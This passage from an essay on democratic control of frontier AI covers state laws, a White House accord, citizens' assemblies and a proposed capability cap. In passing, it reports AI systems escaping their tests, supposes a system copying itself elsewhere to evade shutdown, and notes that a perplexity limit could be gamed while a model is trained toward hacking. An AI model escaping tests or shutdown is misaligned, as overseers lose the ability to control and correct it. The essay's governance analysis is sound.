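An analysis for the California State Assembly called the bill's approach "very light-touch" and much narrower than SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed in 2024. Another analysis, from the California Legislature, lists amendments that made the bill lighter. Legislators cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, which a company with $500 million in annual revenue takes in every 18 hours. They also let companies withhold their risk assessments of internally used models from the public, though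 the state receives confidential summaries. These assessments would matter most if the danger came from systems improving themselves inside a company before release.

Disclosure is still useful because employees and journalists can compare what a company does with what it promised, and a materially false statement about catastrophic risk is now illegal. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, requires the same frameworks and transparency reports, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The act also creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that this office can write rules, so New York can adjust some details without passing another law.

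Illinois went further with SB 315, which its governor signed in July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) explains that large developers will have to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028 and publish a redacted copy of the report. The auditor will check whether the company complied with the law and whether its internal controls work, not whether its models are safe enough. A company whose framework accepted a 1 percent chance of catastrophe could therefore pass every year. The company also chooses and pays the auditor, who may lose a client by finding too many faults.

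The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six companies signed on September 29, 2026, has less force than any of these laws. The companies promised internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Reuters reported in December that they had agreed to form safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. But the accord creates no legally binding rules (Kanchwala, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The White House was considering whether to give it legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

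| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) | SB 315 (Illinois) | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who made it | Legislature and governor | Legislature and governor | Legislature and governor | President and six companies |
| Main duty | Publish and follow a safety framework | The same, under an office that can write rules | The same, with a yearly outside audit | Internal controls, audits and board oversight |
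| Does it bind? | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Can the public refuse a model? | No | No | No | No |
| Who can reverse it | The state legislature or Congress | The state legislature or Congress | The state legislature or Congress | Any company, by leaving |

Congress appears in the table because federal law can override state law. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that the White House is urging Congress to do this. Congress represents all Americans, so it has a good claim to replace three state laws with one national law. If it overrode them without replacing them, the companies would again make these decisions alone.

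### Who may refuse a project

In September 2026, after several incidents in which AI systems escaped their tests, Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new safety rules that revived parts of the bill he had vetoed, according to LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). The resulting recommendations came out on November 18. Newsroom America's *Newsom Unveils Plan for Emergency AI Shutdown Powers and Mandatory Safety Standards* (2026) reports that the state would set the safety standards itself and require independent testing throughout training and deployment. It could also order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI designs its own successor without human input. These are only recommendations, so California doesn't have any of these powers yet.

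When a risk is irreversible, the power to refuse a project in advance is much more useful than the power to shut it down. A shutdown order comes after something has gone wrong, and it would achieve little against a system that had already copied itself elsewhere. A cap could stop a project before it started, as Austria's voters stopped the Zwentendorf reactor before it began operating.

*Democracy needs a faster way to control AI* (Kornbluh, 2026) describes a proposal by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar to ban recursive self-improvement. Another bill, from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would have government-assigned testers check a model before the developer releases it or uses it broadly in-house. Kornbluh wants companies to be required to prove that a model meets safety standards, as drug makers are for new medicines.

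As her title suggests, the usual objection to leaving these decisions to legislatures is that they are too slow. SB 53 took almost nine months from proposal to signature, and Illinois's first audits will come about a year and a half after the governor signed the law. Companies may release several models in that time. But who suffers from a delay depends on what is allowed in the meantime. If companies may release anything that no rule forbids, they benefit from delay. If they need permission first, delay costs them money, which gives them a reason to help the regulator work quickly. Delay also harms patients who are waiting for a cure, as Bostrom would point out, so a permit system needs deadlines. Kornbluh suggests that Congress write default rules that take effect whenever an agency misses a deadline, as it once did for hazardous waste.

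Industry may also capture the regulator, so that the agency serves the companies it is supposed to control. The federal centre that tests AI models has a budget of about $10 million a year, according to Kornbluh, while the Food and Drug Administration spends $2.1 billion overseeing drugs. An agency that small will probably depend on the companies for expertise, and its testing is voluntary. If the government assigned the testers, they would lose their most obvious reason to please the company. Kornbluh would also give a new agency its own source of funding, and let citizens and state attorneys general sue to enforce the rules if the agency didn't. These measures would make capture harder, though not impossible, because a company would have to win over several bodies instead of one.

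### Trade-offs that belong to elected bodies

Even an agency free of capture shouldn't decide every question that reaches it. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo 2026) sorts the work of American agencies into three kinds. Agencies apply fairly definite rules to individual cases, such as whether an applicant's illness counts as a disability. They turn scientific evidence into general rules, such as limits on air pollution. They also make value choices on which reasonable people disagree even when scientists agree, such as how much economic disruption to accept for lower emissions.

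Caputo expects AI to improve the handling of disability claims considerably and to make the evidence behind pollution limits easier to check. But he argues that choices between values need democratic approval, which no technical system can supply, however capable. An agency that let an AI make those choices would risk "values laundering", in which a political decision looks like a neutral calculation. He would use AI to show elected representatives what they are choosing between and who would gain or lose.

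Suppose a flood wall would prevent $1 billion of damage 50 years from now. Economists value future money less than present money, by a yearly percentage called the discount rate. At 3 percent the benefit is worth about $228 million today, and at 7 percent about $34 million. A wall that costs $100 million is therefore worth building at 3 percent but not at 7 percent. The choice of rate depends partly on how much people today should sacrifice for people later, yet it can easily end up in an appendix. Caputo imagines a tool that would let a legislator's staff ask which assumptions a conclusion depends on and how it changes under different ones.

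This partly answers the objection that the public and its representatives know too little to decide. At present they would have to read records that few people can get through. One recent revision of the American limit on fine soot took three years to change a single number, and the agency had to process 700,000 comments. A legislator doesn't need to master all that to have a view about the discount rate, if somebody tells her it matters. The agency could bias the tool by how it frames the options, so Caputo proposes having an independent body check samples of the tool's answers.

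Somebody also has to sort the decisions into the three kinds, and value judgments turn up in the middle of technical work, as the argument over rat livers showed. Caputo would require agencies to identify the value judgments in their AI systems and explain in the public record how they made them. An agency may miss some, but its critics could then challenge those.

Deciding how much risk of catastrophe to accept in return for AI's benefits means choosing between values, and recent court decisions have made it harder for an agency to make that choice alone. Under the major questions doctrine, an agency needs clear permission from Congress before it makes a choice of great public importance. A federal agency would therefore probably need a statute that plainly gave it the power to refuse a frontier model. In June 2026 the Supreme Court also ended the rule that had let Congress protect the heads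 of expert agencies from dismissal by the president. Voters now know more clearly whom to blame for an agency's decisions, but a president who dislikes a refusal can replace the person who made it. A limit that is meant to last should therefore be in the statute itself.

Caputo admits that Congress often can't or won't make these choices, in which case the agencies make them by default. Abiri would let the public take part when an agency writes its rules. Their participation would make default decisions more acceptable, though it would still be better for Congress to decide.

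### When companies ask the public

Frontier AI developers have also consulted the public themselves. In 2023, Anthropic and a partner recruited a roughly representative group of about 1,000 Americans to help write principles for Claude, in an exercise called Collective Constitutional AI. Participants proposed and evaluated principles. Anthropic then removed duplicates, reworded some of the rest and trained a research model on the result. Landemore reports in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* that this model gave less biased answers than the standard one in some areas. Anthropic later used one of the public's clauses in training a model that it released. But a small internal team, with help from Claude and a few outside experts, wrote the new constitution that Anthropic published for Claude in January 2026.

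Meta's Community Forums were larger and involved more discussion. In 2022, nearly 6,500 people from 32 countries met online in small groups to discuss harassment on the company's virtual reality platform. Two more forums, in 2023 and 2024, each brought together over 1,000 people from several countries to talk about chatbots, including how open they should be with users and what data they should keep. The results informed Meta's policies and products, but the company hadn't promised to follow them.

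Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2025), in *Democratic AI is Possible*, offer a scale for grading such exercises by how much power the company gives up:

| Level | What the democratic process does |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing, because the company decides alone |
| 1 | Gives advice, which the company interprets as it likes |
| 2 | Writes a specific decision, which takes effect unless the company changes or vetoes it by a method fixed in advance |
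| 3 | Makes a decision that the company can't veto |
| 4 | Makes binding decisions that start automatically, for example before every new release |
| 5 | Also decides when and how the public should decide |

They put Meta's forums at level 1 and think Anthropic's exercise arguably belongs there too. Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions to remove individual posts, reaches level 4 because its rulings on them bind the company. But nobody designed the Board to represent the public, so a high level isn't enough to make a process democratic. Ovadya and colleagues therefore assess separately whether participants are representative and well informed, whether the company can really bind itself, and whether the public trusts the result. (Two of the scale's 14 authors worked at Meta's AI lab, though they didn't grade the company generously.)

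The scale makes exaggeration easier to spot. A company that announces a "global democratic process" has to explain why the process isn't level 1. But a level applies only to the questions the company has handed over. A developer could reach level 5 on how politely its chatbot declines a request and stay at level 0 on whether to build a system that might kill everyone, which was Lovely's complaint about these exercises. Ovadya and colleagues think the moral case for handing over a decision is strongest when it affects outsiders, when they can't reasonably opt out, and when the effects are large enough to justify the process. A decision to build superintelligence meets all of these conditions better than any question the companies have yet put to the public.

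Ovadya and colleagues disagree with critics who would leave the whole matter to governments, because companies understand their systems better, can act faster than legislators, and operate in many countries at once. Those are good reasons for a company to consult people in addition to obeying the law, but they don't make consultation a substitute for law, since even a company that accepts a binding process can usually end it by changing its own rules.

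### A limit that companies would set together

On November 30, 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI developers agree on limits to how far their systems may exceed human ability. The limits would rise over time, and a developer would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before passing each one. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026).

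They suggested measuring ability by *perplexity*, which shows how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen. If the model gives the words that actually appear the probabilities p1, p2 and so on up to pN, then:

perplexity = (1 / (p1 × p2 × … × pN))^(1/N)

A model that gave every correct word a probability of 1/8 would have a perplexity of 8, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely words each time. A better model has a lower perplexity, so a limit would set the lowest perplexity a model may have.

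Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied four days later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to work with OpenAI, but he thought that the measure missed much of what makes models capable and that companies could easily game it. He also expected the measure to push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for success at tasks. A developer could keep a model's perplexity just above the limit while rewarding it for successful hacking until it was extremely good at it. Kaplan's objections seem right, but they count against this measure rather than the idea of a limit.

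The proposal comes closer than the three state laws to creating a power to refuse, because a developer that reached the limit would have to stop until it had shown that its safeguards worked. But the companies would agree on the limits themselves, and any of them could leave the agreement unless governments enforced it. Once experts had found a good measure, a legislature could adopt it and set the limit itself.

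### Choosing people by lot

Some political theorists would give part of legislators' work to ordinary people chosen by lot, because legislators have to win elections and please donors. Organisers of a citizens' assembly usually invite thousands of people at random, then draw members from those who accept so that the group matches the population in traits such as age, sex and region. The members meet for several weekends, question experts and advocates, talk in small groups with a trained facilitator, and vote on recommendations.

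A jury of 12 drawn at random from the flood city would include no one from Harbourside about 7 percent of the time. A panel of 100 would almost certainly include some residents of Harbourside, and the organisers can guarantee exactly 20. It's harder to correct for who accepts the invitation. If half of a country worries about AI, and worried people are twice as likely to accept, two-thirds of the volunteers will be worried. Matching the volunteers to the population by age and region won't correct this unless the organisers also ask what they think about AI.

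Ireland has used citizens' assemblies to prepare decisions that politicians found too difficult. In 2017, after five weekends on abortion, 64 percent of an assembly's members voted to recommend allowing it for any reason. The government held a referendum on changing the constitution the next year, and 66 percent of voters approved the change. France's Citizens' Convention on Climate worked less well. President Macron had promised to pass on its proposals "without filter", but he rejected some of them, and others became law in a weaker form. Both assemblies only advised, and their influence depended on what elected politicians did next.

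The political theorist Hélène Landemore argues that such groups are also likely to decide well. Her case in *Democratic Reason* (2013) draws on work by Lu Hong and Scott Page about how groups solve problems, and goes roughly like this:

1. On a hard problem, each person eventually gets stuck at some answer that he or she can't improve.
2. People who think alike get stuck in the same places, however able they are.
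3. People who think differently can often carry on from where someone else got stuck.
4. So a varied group of reasonably able people can do better than a group of the ablest people who all think alike.
5. Nobody knows in advance which differences will help, so the safest way to get them is to include many people or to choose at random.

For example, three excellent engineers with the same training might all settle on a concrete wall. A tenant in Lowfield might mention that the drains flood her street before the river does, and a bus driver might know that the planned evacuation route jams every Friday. The members can arrive ignorant of hydrology, as long as they can learn and don't all have the same gaps. This answers the charge of public ignorance better than claiming that voters know more than they seem to.

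The argument assumes that members recognise a better answer when somebody proposes one, which is easier for questions about drains than for questions about justice. It is also weaker when the alternative to an assembly is a machine rather than a committee of experts. If the flood planner already knew about the drains and the buses, and could consider every approach that 100 residents might suggest, the residents would add little to the search for means. An assembly would then need another justification for choosing the aims, such as everybody's equal chance of serving on it. But with 100 places for 25,000 people, that chance is 1 in 250, and nobody can vote the members out. An assembly is therefore better suited to advising voters and their representatives than to replacing them.

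### An assembly for the whole world

The legislators who passed SB 53 answer to Californians, about one in 200 of the world's people. The law helps foreigners a little, because anyone can read the frameworks that companies publish, but foreigners who would die in a catastrophe had no vote on it. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), Landemore and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister, propose a citizens' assembly that would represent all of humanity and be independent of the companies and national governments.

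Landemore and Tang wrote in September 2026, shortly after Amodei had called for slower progress and promised outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have. Altman had agreed within hours. Landemore and Tang thought the race would continue anyway, because each company fears its rivals and the American and Chinese governments fear each other. They compared this to Jean-Jacques Rousseau's stag hunt, in which hunters can catch a stag if they all keep to their posts, but the stag escapes if any of them leaves to catch a hare. Every hunter would rather have the stag, and leaves only because he doubts the others will stay.

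Suppose that slowing down together is worth 4 to each side, racing is worth 3 whatever the other side does, and slowing down alone is worth nothing. If p is the chance that the other side will slow down, then slowing down is the better choice when:

4p > 3

Each side therefore has to be more than 75 percent sure that the other will hold back. More players make this harder. If a company needed five rivals to hold back and thought each one 95 percent likely to do so, it would put the chance that all five did at 77 percent, which is barely enough. With nine rivals, the chance would be 63 percent.

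If this is the right model, the players need reassurance more than force. Landemore and Tang think that takes inspection and a witness whom every side believes. Evaluators can't reassure a rival government if the companies hire them and choose the thresholds they use. But if winning the race alone were worth 5, the players would be in a prisoner's dilemma, and each would race even if it was certain that the other would hold back. Landemore and Tang reject this model because a lead that ends in catastrophe is worth nothing to whoever holds it. But a leader who thinks the danger is exaggerated still has reason to race, and an assembly would have to change that leader's mind or make racing politically damaging.

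An assembly of ordinary people couldn't inspect a data centre, so it would need technical inspectors it trusted. It could decide what pace of AI development was acceptable and report publicly whether anyone had exceeded it. If 1,000 members were chosen in proportion to national populations, about 170 would come from China and 40 from the United States. Some members would live under governments that punish dissent, and a secret ballot would protect their votes better than their speeches. No government would have to obey the assembly's decisions, but 96 percent of its seats would go to people outside the United States, whom an American law leaves out, and no existing body comes close to including them to that extent.

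Landemore accepts that a full assembly might come too late, so she proposes a faster process. AI companies would first use their chatbots, which each reach around a billion people, to ask people around the world what AI should do and what it should never do. This would produce a draft within months. People would then discuss the draft with one another online to test and correct it. Finally, national assemblies and referendums would feed into a global assembly that could approve, change or replace the text. She compares the text's likely force to that of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which no court enforces but governments find embarrassing to break.

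She concedes that the first draft would have limited legitimacy, since chatbot users may not be typical of humanity and the models don't summarise neutrally. She cites an investigation by The Economist which found that the answers of 25 leading models often reflected more extreme values than those of the average person in the 88 countries used for comparison. A few companies could also capture the process, because they would own the systems that turned the public's answers into rules for them. Her later stages are meant to correct these problems, and she wants the United Nations to run the last one. The plan is sensible if the later stages happen, but a company happy with the first draft would have little reason to pay for them.

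### Dividing the decisions in the flood city

The flood city needs several of these bodies, because its decisions differ in how technical they are, how fast somebody has to make them and who bears the risk. It could divide them like this:

| Decision | Who decides | Who can reverse it |
|---|---|---|
| The highest chance of flooding that any district may face | Voters, with a majority in each district | The same two majorities |
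| Walls or homes, and which wall | The council, after advice from a panel chosen by lot | The next council, until building starts |
| How bad a missed flood is compared with a false alarm | The council | The council, every year |
| Gate movements and evacuation orders in a storm | The planner, within the limits above | The engineer on duty |
| Compensation for people who lose by the plan | The council sets the rules and a tribunal hears claims | The council, or a court on appeal |
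| Work that pushes water towards a village across the river | A river authority on which the village has seats | The authority, or the national legislature |
| Replacing or updating the planner | The council, after an independent test | The council |
| Whether a company may build a more powerful AI | The national legislature, and other countries by treaty | The legislature, or the parties to the treaty |

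The voters should set the maximum risk before anyone draws up a plan. A limit of 1 in 100 would rule out the high wall, which leaves Lowfield with a risk of 1 in 50, and Harbourside's owners would vote against that limit if they had already seen the plan for the wall. Requiring a majority in each district stops Lowfield from using its 80 percent of the votes to cancel Harbourside's protection. But it also lets 2,501 people in Harbourside block a change that everybody else wants, which is a serious drawback and a reason to use the double majority for this question only.

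The council decides, on the panel's advice, because residents can vote it out. If the council ignores that advice, it should have to explain why in public. Each year the council votes on how to weigh missed floods against false alarms. That vote sets the planner's threshold, so it can order an evacuation in the middle of the night without waiting for a debate.

An update to the planner can change the city's policy. Caputo proposes that an agency give notice whenever a new version of its AI would materially change outcomes or who is affected. The city could run the old and new versions on records of its last 1,000 dangerous tides. If the new version would have evacuated Lowfield half as often, the council should vote on the update, even if the developer calls it a bug fix.

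Foreigners who face a risk from American AI are in the same position as the village across the river. The villagers can't vote in the city, however fair its elections are, so they need seats on a body that can refuse the work. Rivers often have such authorities because the same neighbours have to deal with each other every year. Countries have no similar body for frontier AI and would have to create one by treaty.

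The council has power only over its own AI planner. It can refuse to buy a system or disconnect one from the gates. If the city were in California, SB 53 would stop the council from regulating frontier models, so residents worried about the next model would have to take that up with their legislators.
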